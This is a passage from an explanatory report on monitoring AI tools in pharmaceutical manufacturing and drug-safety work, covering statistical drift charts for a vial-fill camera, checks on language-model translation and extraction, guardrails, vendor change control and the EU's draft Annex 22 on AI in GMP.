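A common choice for the last step is the population stability index. For each band, the team calculates

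(live share − training share) × ln(live share / training share)

and adds up the results, where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. The next table shows what might happen as a lamp dims.

| Brightness band | Training images | Live images | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Dark | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
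| Middle | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| Bright | 20% | 12% | 0.041 |
| Brightest | 20% | 8% | 0.110 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.315 |

The limit for this index is better set during validation, by deliberately dimming the lights, photographing vials of known volume, and noting the value at which the readings start to go wrong. Lenders use the index to monitor credit-scoring models and often treat a value above 0.25 as a large change, but that convention has no special relevance to vials. Standard significance tests are less useful here because, with 20,000 images per batch, they would flag differences far too small to matter.

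A high index shows only that the images have changed. The model may still read darker images accurately, in which case replacing the lamp is enough. Readings can also go wrong while every measured property of the images stays the same, which is a more serious problem.

This could easily happen with fill levels, because a camera records the height of the liquid and the specification concerns its volume. In a vial with an inner diameter of 22 mm, 10.5 mL of liquid stands about 27.6 mm high. If a new supplier's vials have the same outer diameter but slightly thicker walls, making the inner diameter 0.05 mm smaller, the same volume stands about 0.13 mm higher. A system that learned from the old vials would overestimate the volume by about 0.05 mL. The images would look normal, so the company needs measured volumes to find the error.

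### Charting the gap between AI readings and measured volumes

The release sample provides the measured volumes at little extra cost. Staff subtract each sampled vial's measured volume from the AI reading, then average the differences across the batch's sample. This works only if the system records an estimated volume as well as a pass or fail.

The gap between the AI readings and the measured volumes is a better guide to the AI's accuracy than the AI readings alone. If the filling machine begins to deliver an extra 0.05 mL, both rise and the average gap stays the same. The gap grows if the AI begins to read 0.05 mL too high, because only the AI readings rise.

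Suppose the gaps for single vials average zero when the system works properly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 mL. If staff measure four vials per batch, the average gap has a standard error, or typical random variation from batch to batch, of 0.1 / √4 = 0.05 mL. If the AI system reads 0.05 mL too high, the average gap shifts by one standard error, which the team can't reliably distinguish from chance in a single batch.

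The shift still matters. Suppose that the labeled volume is 10 mL, and the target fill is 10.5 mL to allow for liquid that a syringe can't withdraw. The company rejects any vial that the AI reads as below 10.2 mL. The shift raises the share of vials containing only 10.1 mL that the system wrongly passes from 16% to 31%. If each batch has 100 such vials, about 15 more of them get through.

If all the other vials contain exactly 10.5 mL, rejects for underfilling fall from about 111 to 74 per batch, and managers who watched only the number of rejects would wrongly think the filling line had improved.

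#### The three-sigma chart

A three-sigma chart raises an alarm when a batch's average gap is more than three standard errors from zero, here 0.15 mL in either direction. If the system is working properly and the gaps follow a normal distribution, false alarms occur in about one batch in 370.

After a shift of one standard error, a batch crosses the limit if chance variation adds another two standard errors in the same direction. The probability of that is about 2.3%, so the chart takes 1 / 0.023, or about 44 batches on average, to detect the shift. It is slow because it compares each batch with the limit separately, so twenty batches in a row could have an average gap of 0.06 mL without an alarm.

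#### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small differences over successive batches. Let z be a batch's average gap divided by the standard error. After each batch, the team updates a running total S:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − 0.5)

The team subtracts 0.5 so that ordinary chance variation tends to bring the total, S, back to zero. A lasting shift of one standard error adds about 0.5 per batch on average, so S climbs, and it triggers an alarm when it exceeds 5. To detect readings that are too low, the team keeps a second total in the same way but with the sign of z reversed.

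This example shows ten batches after the AI has started to read too high.

| Batch | Average gap (mL) | z | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.060 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 6 | −0.005 | −0.1 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.090 | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 0.055 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.045 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

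No gap comes close to 0.15 mL, so the three-sigma chart never raises an alarm. The running total passes 5 at batch 10, which is typical for a shift of this size. The next table gives the average number of batches before an alarm for shifts of different sizes.

| Constant error in the AI readings | Three-sigma chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.025 mL, half a standard error | 155 | 38 |
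| 0.05 mL, one standard error | 44 | 10 |
| 0.10 mL, two standard errors | 6 | 4 |
| 0.15 mL, three standard errors | 2 | 3 |

At four batches a week, the cumulative-sum chart would detect the 0.05 mL error in about two and a half weeks and the three-sigma chart in about 11. The cumulative-sum chart also gives slightly fewer false alarms. About 150 extra underfilled vials would get through before the alarm with the cumulative-sum chart, and about 660 with the three-sigma chart. The three-sigma chart is a little faster only for large, sudden errors. A factory can run both if it accepts somewhat more false alarms.

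These figures assume that the team knows the normal average gap and its variation. In practice the team has to estimate both from early batches, and using only a handful could make either chart too sensitive or too slow. The batches also need to be reasonably independent. If each technician measures slightly differently and works for a week at a time, the gaps will rise and fall together and cause more false alarms.

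### Finding the cause

An alarm means that two measurements disagree, and either could be wrong. A technician's balance may be badly calibrated, for example, so the team should check the measuring equipment before concluding that the AI is wrong. Ideally, another person should remeasure the same vials with different equipment.

Two reference sets can narrow down the cause. Stored images with agreed volumes test the software alone. Sealed vials of known volume, which staff pass in front of the camera, test the lights, camera and software together. If the software reads the stored images as before but now reads the sealed vials too high, the camera or lighting has probably changed. If both sets pass and the gap in live batches persists, the team should suspect the new vials, the product or the measuring method. Sealed vials made from the old glass would pass even if the new glass was causing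 the problem.

### Responding to the decline

The quickest response is usually to measure more vials from each batch. If staff measure 16 instead of four, the standard error halves to 0.025 mL, so an error of 0.05 mL becomes a shift of two standard errors. The average time to detect it falls from 10 batches to four on the cumulative-sum chart and from 44 to six on the three-sigma chart. The larger sample also gives the quality unit better evidence about each batch's average fill, so the unit relies less on the AI when deciding whether to release the batch.

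By the same calculation, a company that cuts its sample from 16 vials to four to save money will take longer to notice a decline, even if the model's formal risk rating stays at medium. A long run of good results is therefore a weak reason for a deep cut, because the company relies on the sample to detect when results get worse.

FDA lists five possible outcomes when the company or the agency concludes that a model is not credible enough for its risk. These outcomes belong to the last step of the initial assessment, which the Drug B example does not reach. Applying them to a model that gets worse in use is therefore an inference, but it seems fair because FDA also expects companies to repeat parts of the assessment when a change affects performance.

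| FDA's possible outcome | How it might apply to a decline in Drug B's system |
|---|---|
| Add other evidence to reduce the model's influence | Measure more vials from each batch, or weigh every vial |
| Assess the model more rigorously or add development data | Retrain it with images of the new glass and test it on separate batches |
| Add controls that reduce the risk | Raise the reject limit from 10.20 to 10.25 mL while the AI reads 0.05 mL too high |
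| Change the modelling approach | Use a model that takes the vial's inner diameter into account |
| Reject or revise the context of use | Withdraw the system, or use it only for vials made from the old glass |

Raising the reject limit is easy and exactly offsets a constant error of 0.05 mL. But if the error varies between deliveries of glass, a single adjustment will be too large for some batches and too small for others. While any such fix is in place, the team should keep updating the gap chart against the original baseline to see whether the error is growing.

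A larger sample also can't replace the AI's check on every vial. Even a sample of 64 has a 73% chance of containing none of the 100 underfilled vials in a batch of 20,000. If the model becomes too unreliable to use, the factory needs another way to check every vial, such as automatic weighing or trained inspectors. It should validate that method in advance, because otherwise it may have to stop the line.

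### Batches made since the last good check

An alarm also casts doubt on earlier batches. The company records the event as a deviation and works back to the last check that gives good evidence the system was reading correctly, which depends on the cause. Sealed reference vials that passed on Monday morning would show that the camera and lights were working then, but not that the system could read new glass correctly. If the glass caused the error, the affected period starts with the first batch filled into it.

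If the cause is unknown, the company can roughly estimate when the error began by finding the last time the running total on the cumulative-sum chart was zero. In the example, that was just before batch 1, so all ten batches are suspect. The company should also include a few earlier batches, because chance variation can keep the total at zero for a while after an error begins. At 20,000 vials per batch, the ten batches contain 200,000 vials. If the company had relied on the three-sigma chart and detected the problem after 44 batches, 880,000 vials would be suspect.

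The quality unit can hold any affected batches that are still in the factory or the company's warehouses. In *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing*, Eglovitch (2026) reported on a talk by Tina Kiang, who directs the division for regulations and guidance in FDA's drug quality office. Kiang said that the quality unit controls how a manufacturer uses an AI model's output. The unit can therefore refuse to release a batch that the AI passed. After correcting the system, the company can reinspect the held vials and reject those that fail.

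Stored readings can make this work much faster. If the AI read 0.05 mL too high, the vials that passed only because of the error are those with readings between 10.20 and 10.25 mL. In the illustration, about 37 vials per batch would fall in that range, and 15 of them would be underfilled. The company could recheck only those vials if it can match each reading to its vial. Otherwise it would have to run the whole batch past the camera again. Neither approach would find the 16 underfilled vials per batch that the system misses even when working normally.

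US factory rules require companies to investigate any unexplained discrepancy thoroughly, whether or not the batch has already left the company. The investigation must also cover other batches and products that may have the same problem. If a second medicine uses the same glass and the same inspection model, the company has to look at that medicine too.

The company will still have some evidence about the shipped batches. Staff measured a sample from each batch before release, and those measurements remain valid if the equipment was working properly. The measurements can show that the average fill was right but can't rule out scattered underfilled vials. The factory rules also require manufacturers to keep reserve samples from each batch, generally until a year after its expiry date, and staff can measure these. If the company stored the images, it can run them through the corrected model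 to estimate how many underfilled vials passed the camera check.

A shipped batch may have met its specification even if the AI system was biased. If the company learns that a shipped batch failed, it generally has three working days to alert FDA when the product is an approved drug. Biological products have separate rules. The company also has to consider a recall, which depends partly on how many vials are likely to be underfilled and partly on what a short dose could do to a patient. In the illustration, the error let through about 150 extra underfilled vials among 200,000. For some medicines the missing fraction of a millilitre would be harmless, while for others it could leave a patient without a full final dose. Recalling all 200,000 vials might also cause a shortage, so the company needs medical advice as well as the inspection data.

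## A language model that extracts, translates or drafts safety text

A language model that fills in a case record or translates a doctor's letter can be correct in many different wordings, so staff can't measure its error by subtraction, as they can when they compare the vial camera's number with a measured volume. Before a team can tell whether the output has got worse, it has to decide what counts as an error and how much each kind matters.

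CIOMS describes two examples from drug companies. In the first (Use Case A), a company tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could extract data from incoming safety reports. Software converted the documents to a uniform format, GPT-4 filled in a template, and more software matched the answers to the values the database allows. The tool extracted an average of 69.4 data points per case, and people had to correct 2.4 of them. The company estimated that it saved about 20 minutes per case, or 39%. This was a trial in which four experienced professionals processed selected cases, so it can't show how the tool would perform after a year.

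Use Case C is a tool in routine use that translates safety reports into English. A vendor launched it in 2021 for Portuguese reports and later added Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. Human translators check every output and now correct fewer than 10%.

CIOMS doesn't report a decline in either tool, so the declines below are illustrative. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* found that much of the research on such tools is still at the proof-of-concept stage. All of these examples come from safety work. A European draft rule addresses whether manufacturers may use such models in making medicines.

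### The same input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should give the same text every time.

The output of a model that a supplier hosts can change even when the user sees no change in the model. *A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data* reports a test in which the same named version of GPT-3.5 processed the same clinical notes in April and May 2023, with the same prompt and a temperature of zero. Only 91.3% of the extracted tumour stages and diagnoses matched. The researchers considered the model stable, but a safety department might not, since nearly 9% of the answers had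 changed.

Dietrich and Hollstein (2025), in *Performance and Reproducibility of Large Language Models in Named Entity Recognition*, asked whether such models could form part of a validated GxP system. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with models that a company can run on its own computers, testing how well each found seven kinds of medical term in text. GPT-4, given no examples, did about as well as T5, a small model they had trained for the task. T5 was significantly better at recognising combinations, such as a product and the event linked to it. Both GPT models failed the reproducibility test, although OpenAI had recently added features to make the output more consistent.

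One of these features was a "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the supplier's configuration. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* (Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the experiments, answers could differ when the fingerprint was the same and match when it was different. A matching fingerprint is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed. The locally run models were much more consistent, partly because they avoid the unpredictable parallel processing of large cloud systems.

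Those GPT models are now old, but later models still show some variation. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, two local models gave identical results in three runs when researchers fixed the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. Google's hosted Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't let them fix the seed, and in one set of papers, the number it left for people to screen ranged from 78 to 82. Variation that small is no reason to reject a hosted model, but a team needs to know how much the results normally vary before it can recognise a real change.

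### Wrong text can read well

In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) measured how far readability and accuracy can diverge. They trained a language model on about 131,000 safety reports from the drug company GSK and had it turn 210 Japanese reports into English narratives. Two safety experts judged each narrative independently, and a senior expert settled disagreements.

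The experts rated 62% of the narratives as mostly or completely clear but only 35% as clinically accurate, so at least 27% were both clear and inaccurate. About 60% had a wrong drug name or other incorrect drug information, and 71% had a wrong or missing side effect or outcome.

The model was far smaller than today's commercial ones, so these rates are weak evidence of how current tools perform. Glaser, Raghu and colleagues report a newer GSK test in *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*. A commercial model read 89 scientific articles and correctly identified every abstract with a reportable side effect and every article with pregnancy information. Of its 89 full-article summaries, 84 were accurate, and the errors came from complicated tables. These results are good, but the test was small. Only seven articles contained pregnancy information,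 and a tool with a true recall of 65% would have a 5% chance of finding all seven.

Omissions are harder to spot than invented content, as the consultancy Exponent (2026) points out in an article on generative AI in drug companies. A reviewer who reads only the English narrative may notice an odd drug name, but has to read the original as well to notice that a second hospital stay was left out.

### Measuring normal variation

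A team can measure stability by giving the tool the same inputs several times. *The Transformative Potential of Large Language Models in Mining Electronic Health Records* ran a model on the same 250 clinical reports ten times over ten consecutive days. Spreading the runs out is sensible because a hosted system may behave differently when it is busy or after an unannounced update.

The team should compare data fields rather than whole texts, because two narratives may differ in every sentence and still give the same drug, dose, event and outcome. For each field, the team can calculate the share of cases in which all the runs agree. If the runs agree on the patient's age in 99.5% of cases and on the suspected drug in 96%, the drug field needs more attention.

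A stable answer may still be wrong, since a tool that always confuses the same two brand names will do so in all ten runs. Repetition is also useful in live work, where the software can process each report three times and send any disagreement on a critical field to a reviewer, although this catches only errors that vary between runs.

### Rerunning a reference set after every change

The team needs to retest the tool after a change to the model, the prompt or the documents that the software looks up and adds to the prompt. Earlier work had shown that such tools are highly sensitive to prompt wording, so researchers compared several wordings in a 30-patient pilot of *irAE-GPT*, a system that finds side effects of cancer immunotherapy in medical records.

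Retrieval sources can matter even more. In another CIOMS example, Use Case D, GPT-4 turned plain-language questions into database queries. Only 8.3% of its queries passed when it had just a description of the database's structure, compared with 78.3% when the software also supplied a document explaining the business context. CIOMS notes that changes to the database could make the document less useful, so experts would have to maintain it. If nobody did, the output could get much worse even if the model and prompt stayed the same.

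A retest could work like this:

1. Specialists choose past reports that cover every language, source and critical field, including difficult ones such as drugs with similar names. Two of them agree on the correct answers.
2. The team runs the approved version several times and counts each type of error. This gives the normal range.
3. After a change, the team runs the new version the same number of times before it handles live reports.
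4. Software lists the critical fields in which the two versions usually give different answers, and specialists read those cases.
5. The team approves, restricts or rejects the new version using limits it fixed beforehand.

Suppose a model normally makes between 9 and 13 critical errors per run on a set of 300 reports. A single run with 14 errors would prove little, but three runs of the new version with 18, 19 and 21 would be strong evidence that it is worse.

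Comparing the versions case by case is more sensitive than comparing their total scores. If the new version gets the drug wrong in 12 reports that the old one got right, and gets it right in 3 that the old one got wrong, the overall score falls by only three percentage points. But if the two versions were equally good, a split this bad or worse for the new one would happen less than 2% of the time.

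The agreed answers also need checking. Before testing their model, Hakim and colleagues had two bilingual specialists review a contractor's existing human translations of the 210 reports. Only 29 of the translations had nothing missing or added. A company that treated old translations as correct answers would give the new tool a higher score for repeating their mistakes.

#### Why a translation score can hide a wrong drug

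The team in Use Case C recalculates a BLEU score with each model update. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 1 by counting the words and sequences of two to four words it shares with a reference translation. Within six months, the tool reached 0.6, which CIOMS equates with the quality of a human translator.

BLEU gives every word the same weight. Take a 100-word translation that matches its reference exactly, for a score of 1. Replacing the drug's name with another drug's name changes one single word, two pairs, three triples and four sequences of four. The score is then

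(99/100 × 97/99 × 95/98 × 93/97)^(1/4) ≈ 0.974

If the translation instead has the right drug but says "admitted to hospital" where the reference says "hospitalised", the score drops to about 0.955, so the harmless rewording lowers the score more than the dangerous mistake does. BLEU can still show that translation quality has dropped across a whole language, but the team needs a separate count of errors in drug names, events, outcomes and dates.

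### Counting corrections by severity

Reviewers' corrections to live output provide a second source of evidence for little extra work, provided that the software records each edit and its type. The type matters because corrections can be frequent. Use Case A averaged 2.4 per case. If errors were spread at random, about 91% of cases would need at least one correction, so acting on any correction would mean acting on almost every case.

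A company can classify corrections by the potential consequences of each error. A critical error could change whether or when the company reports a case, or which medicine it attributes the case to. A major error, such as a wrong date for the start of symptoms, could change the medical assessment. A minor error would affect none of these.

The next table shows two months of illustrative corrections, before and after a supplier's update. The tool handles 1,000 cases a month with 70 data points each, and people review them all.

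| Corrections | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug name (critical) | 4 | 20 |
| Other critical errors | 16 | 16 |
| Major errors | 380 | 364 |
| Minor errors | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Total | 2,400 | 2,300 |
| Data points needing no correction | 96.6% | 96.7% |

Wrong drug names have increased fivefold, even though average quality has improved slightly and reviewers may well like the new version because they have less to fix. The increase is still hard to see when errors are weighted by severity. With ten points for a critical error, three for a major one and one for a minor one, the total rises by only 0.4%, from 3,340 to 3,352.

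A separate trigger for drug-name errors works much better. If the tool normally makes four of these errors a month, ten or more will occur by chance in about 0.8% of months, compared with 99.5% of months at the new rate.

A wrong drug name can do more damage than most errors because it can lead staff to set aside a valid case. According to Hakim and colleagues, a valid report for GSK's safety database must have an identifiable reporter and patient, a suspected reaction and a suspected GSK product. If a model replaces the GSK product with a competitor's, staff may conclude that the report isn't theirs to process.

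#### What changes under sampled review

The team behind the translation tool is considering checking samples instead of everything, with sample sizes that vary by language. In the illustration, a 10% sample would contain an average of 0.4 wrong drug names a month before the update and two afterwards. An alarm set to go off at two or more wrong names in the sample would give a false alarm in 6% of normal months and detect the decline in only 59% of bad ones. After the update, about 18 of the 20 wrong names each month would enter the database.

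The company could review the narrative in only a sample of cases and still have someone check the drug name in every case. At one minute each, checking the name in the 900 unsampled cases would take 15 hours a month.

Languages with few reports need a minimum sample size. If the company receives 50 Dutch reports a month, a 10% sample is five reports. If one in ten Dutch translations contains a critical error, a sample of five has a 41% chance of including at least one, while a sample of 25 has a 93% chance.

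Automation bias can also lower the correction counts. CIOMS says that with full human checking, "any failure of the translation assistant would be immediately detected and corrected", but this assumes that translators never miss an error. Missed errors could have lasting effects because the vendor periodically retrains the tool on the translators' edits. If translators accept a wrong term often enough, it becomes part of the training material. Specialists should therefore check a sample of the edits before each retraining.

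### Guardrails that block or flag outputs

A guardrail automatically checks a model's input or output. Hakim and colleagues built three for their Japanese reports, with very different results.

The first looks for documents that are probably not safety reports. It converts each document into a list of numbers representing its content and measures the distance to the nearest known safety reports. The researchers tested it with 25 documents that didn't belong, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. A randomly chosen one of these had an 80% chance of looking more unusual than a randomly chosen genuine report, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough for sending odd documents to a person, but not for discarding them automatically.

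The second check compares drug names. Software searches the Japanese original and the English narrative for every name in a drug dictionary, treating brand and generic names as equivalent. If a name appears in only one text, the software takes the case out of normal processing for correction. In a random sample of 20 cases, the check flagged every drug name the model had invented.

That is the study's most promising result, but the sample was small. Even if it had contained 20 invented names, finding all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. The check also can't recognise misspelled names, and it overlooks a misspelling when the correct name appears elsewhere in the same narrative. It would presumably also flag or miss new products until someone added them to the dictionary. The method worked less well for side effects. Many terms failed to match even in the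 human translations, perhaps because people describe side effects in ordinary words.

The third guardrail highlights words about which the model was uncertain. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely the model spread its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the probability of each token, and the sum covers all the tokens. If two tokens each have a 50% probability, H is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, H is 0.06. A reviewer might expect errors to cluster where H is high.

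Narratives that the experts judged clinically accurate unexpectedly tended to have higher average entropy than inaccurate ones. The researchers suggest that the model may have been overconfident in the cases it was likeliest to get wrong. A company that sent reviewers only the narratives with the highest entropy would have tended to send them the more accurate ones. Any team that wants to use such a score should first check, on its own reviewed cases, that higher scores go with more errors.

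Drug-name checks cover every case, unlike sampling, so the monthly number of blocked outputs can serve as an early warning. Blocking an invented name before anyone reads it may also be safer than relying on a reviewer to delete it, because the reviewer might later remember the false detail as true.

### Using a second model as a checker

A second language model can compare each output with its source and list the differences, including omissions and changes of meaning that a dictionary can't find. Sugihara and colleagues cite a test on radiology reports in which GPT-4o detected 88% of the errors that researchers had inserted, and two open models detected 79% and 73%.

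Inserted errors may be easier to find than those a language model makes itself. As with the seriousness classifier, the language model and the model that checks it can also fail on the same cases, for example by misreading the same abbreviation. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 cases contain a wrong drug name, and that the checker finds 90% of such errors and wrongly flags 5% of the other cases. Reviewers would read 67 flagged cases, find 18 of the errors and miss two. If half of the errors came from ambiguous text that both models misread, reviewers would read a similar number of flagged cases, 58, but find only nine errors and miss 11.

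A fluent explanation from the checker is also weak evidence. *Confident but unsupported*, an audit of how language models assess drug-induced liver injury, warns that an answer can cite valid records and still overstate what they show.

The team should therefore measure the checker on real errors that reviewers found in the main tool's output, and keep reading a random sample of the cases the checker passes. The checker also needs its own fixed version and reference set. If the checker starts to flag more cases, rerunning it on last month's stored outputs will show whether the checker or the main tool has changed.

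### Fixing the version and rolling back

In Use Case A, the company used GPT-4 as a static model and would test new versions on a broad set of cases before release. Suppliers often identify versions by date. *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, for example, lists its models as GPT-5 of 7 August 2025 and GPT-4.1 of 14 April 2025. The researchers could set the temperature to zero for GPT-4.1 but not for GPT-5, so an upgrade may remove a control that the company's procedure depends on.

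The team has to store the model version together with the prompt, settings, retrieval documents and surrounding software as one numbered package, and log which package produced each output. To roll back, the team has to restore the whole package. If it restores last month's model but keeps this month's prompt, it creates a combination that nobody has tested.

The old version also has to be still available. Some of the models tested in *Performance Evaluation of 18 Generative AI Models (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity)* were no longer available by the time it was published, and one supplier did not disclose version information to users. A company can avoid this problem by keeping a copy of an open model and running it on its own computers, but it then has to maintain the hardware and may need to do more work to match a commercial model's accuracy. As a compromise, Dietrich and Hollstein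 recommend having GPT propose labels for training data and training a smaller model on them. If people check those labels, the company can benefit from GPT's abilities without depending on it for live cases.

A team using a hosted tool would be sensible to approve a second model or keep a manual process ready before the supplier retires the current one. After any rollback, the team should rerun the reference set, because the supplier may have changed something else in the meantime.

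For the lookback, the company can use the logs to identify the cases the faulty version handled, then run a new drug-name check over all of them within hours. This is much quicker than rereading every case, but it catches only errors the check can recognise. Specialists still need to reread a sample for omissions and changed meanings.

### Narrowing the tool's tasks

A company may be able to withdraw a tool from only part of its work. In Use Case A, the scores for matching the correct values ranged from 85% to 100% across fields in clinical study reports, and from 60% to 100% in reports from patient support programmes. If the scores for patient support reports fell, the company could have people process those reports and keep using the tool for clinical studies. Articles with complicated tables could also go straight to a person, given the errors that Glaser and colleagues found.

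The company can also restrict the tool to certain fields. Many electronic reports already contain the drug's name in a structured field, so software can copy it from there and the model can draft the rest. The company could also stop using the model for more open-ended tasks, such as judging whether a drug had caused an event, because the systematic review found that language models were less reproducible at this than at extracting or classifying information.

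Outputs that remain within the tool's scope can follow different routes:

| Result of the automatic checks | What happens to the output |
|---|---|
| A drug name appears in only one of the two texts | Software blocks it until a specialist corrects it |
| Repeated runs disagree on a critical field | A specialist reviews the whole case against the source |
| The document looks unlike a safety report | A person decides whether it is one |
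| No warning | It receives the normal full or sampled review |

These routes take specialists' time, and they take more of it when the tool gets worse. At 1,000 cases a month, a tool that saves 20 minutes per case saves about 333 hours. If 30% of the cases need another 40 minutes of specialist review, that review takes 200 hours and reduces the saving to about 133. At 50%, the extra review uses up all the time saved. The company can calculate this break-even point in advance and use it as one trigger for withdrawing the tool, alongside the triggers for critical errors.

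### Contract terms on changes

The translation tool's vendor manages updates and gives the drug company the records on request, but the drug company remains accountable for the result. CIOMS also says the vendor and the company evaluate the BLEU score together. A company with a less cooperative vendor might learn of an update only when its reviewers start finding strange errors.

A contract can require the vendor to give notice before a change. It should define "change" to include changes to the model, hidden instructions, default settings, content filters and retrieval documents, because any of these can alter the output. The requirement should also cover the vendor's suppliers. In Use Case A, the tailored prompts were on a vendor's system and the model came from OpenAI, so a vendor could promise notice of its own changes and still be unable to give notice of changes to the model.

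The notice period has to be long enough for a retest. Reading 60 changed outputs at 15 minutes each would take specialists 15 hours, but adjusting the prompt and repeating the test could take several weeks. The company would also need access to both model versions during that time, and ideally the right to stay on the old one until the new one passes.

Large suppliers may refuse such terms to a small customer. The company can then run a few dozen reference cases every day to check for unannounced changes, though a set that small will reveal only large ones. An urgent security fix may arrive without notice under any contract. In either case, the safest response is to return to full review until the new version has passed the complete reference set.

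## The European draft rule on AI in manufacturing, Annex 22

Annex 22 is a draft addition to the European Union's GMP guidelines that covers AI in manufacturing. The current draft would allow the vial camera to help decide whether a batch is fit for sale, provided that its parameters are fixed and the manufacturer tests it and keeps monitoring it, but would not allow a language model to do so. Because the annex covers only manufacturing, it wouldn't apply to the seriousness classifier or the translation tool.

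### The text is still a draft

EMA's inspectors wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of 57 national inspectorates and similar bodies. The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). The annex will also matter outside Europe. Factories elsewhere must meet EU rules to export there, and two FDA employees serve on the drafting group, according to Potter's *Innovating Regulation* (2026).

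The draft received about 1,300 comments. In February 2026 EMA expected to publish the final document by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, give early 2027. PIC/S's announcements up to 12 November include several other revised guidelines but no adoption of Annex 22. The July 2025 text is therefore still the only public version, and its wording on language models is the part most likely to change.

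### Which tools the draft covers

The draft applies to AI models in "critical" applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. PIC/S's *Annex 22* requires these models to be static and deterministic (identical inputs always give identical outputs). Models that keep learning during use, models whose output can vary, and generative AI including language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

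A manufacturer may still use a language model for non-critical work if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. The line between critical and non-critical is unclear because the draft doesn't define "direct impact". A tool that drafts training slides is presumably non-critical, but one that summarises a batch record for the person who releases the batch is harder to classify.

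### A tool must do at least as well as the process it replaces

Clause 4.3 requires the acceptance criteria for a model to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The manufacturer therefore has to know how well its people do the job now. Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that most organisations have never measured this.

Measuring human inspectors' detection rate precisely takes a large sample. Suppose a factory mixes 100 defective vials into its inspectors' normal work and they find 90. Their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%, so a model that detects 88% might be better or worse. If they find 900 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

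The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) objected that AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison becomes impossible. This is a fair point for some tools. For example, a camera that inspects every vial may replace a person who inspected a few from each batch, so the company would have to compare how many defective vials get through with each method.

The clause gives a company a natural limit for withdrawing the model, but the limit is too low to serve as the only trigger. If people find 90% of defects and the model found 98% when the company approved it, the model can fall to 91% and still be above the 90% limit. By then it misses 9% of defects instead of 2%, more than four times as many. The company needs another trigger set well above human performance.

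### Confidence scores and "undecided" results

Many classification models produce a confidence score with each answer, usually a number between 0 and 1, meant to show how likely the answer is to be right. Under section 9 of the draft, the system should log these scores during testing, where applicable. The manufacturer should also consider having the model return "undecided" rather than an unreliable answer when the score is very low.

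If a person then handles the undecided cases, human review increases automatically when the model becomes less certain. Suppose a camera system classifies 20,000 vials per batch and normally marks 2% of them, or 400, as undecided. At ten seconds each, an inspector can check these in 67 minutes. If new glass raises the share to 6%, the inspector has 1,200 vials to check, which takes 200 minutes. The team learns of the problem from the first batch, before anyone has measured any vials. The draft calls for logging only during testing, so the company would have to choose to continue it in live use.

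This safeguard fails if the model is confident and wrong. In the fill-level example, the vials with slightly thicker walls would give clear images but misleading readings, so the number of undecided results might not change. People also have to check a sample of the confident answers to find such errors.

They can then calculate the Brier score, one of the metrics that ISPE recommends to the drafters. It is the average of

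(confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and a lower score is better. If a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and 95 are right, the score is 0.048. If only 80 are right, the score is 0.183, although the confidence values are the same as before. Scores from a language model are a weaker guide still, as GSK's entropy test suggested. Drapeau points out that the probability of the next token is not an estimate of whether a statement is true.

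### Changes, monitoring and unfamiliar inputs

Section 10 covers models in daily use. Before putting a model into operation, a manufacturer must place the model, the surrounding system and the whole process under change control. It must then document every change and assess whether the model needs a retest. This applies even to changes in the physical objects the model receives as input, which would include a new type of vial. The manufacturer must fully justify any decision not to retest.

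The company must also be able to detect unauthorised changes. This is easy if it holds the model file, because software can compare the file with the tested version every day. A company that uses a supplier's hosted model can't make this comparison and would have to rely on daily reference cases instead.

The draft requires two kinds of monitoring. The company must regularly check the model's performance against its chosen metrics, for instance to detect deteriorated lighting. It must also check that inputs stay within the range covered by the model's intended use, using drift metrics such as the brightness index described earlier.

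One case shows why the input check matters. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European client whose AI tool classified manufacturing deviations by risk. The person who reported an incident described it and answered a few questions from the tool. The tool then proposed a classification, which the quality team approved. During a periodic review, Bhandari and the client compared results by site and noticed that one site's deviations were always classified as medium or low risk.

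The developers had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and rated deviations as low or medium risk when it didn't find them, including some that should have been rated high. Bhandari doesn't name the client or say how many classifications were wrong, but this is one of the few published accounts of such a failure in live use.

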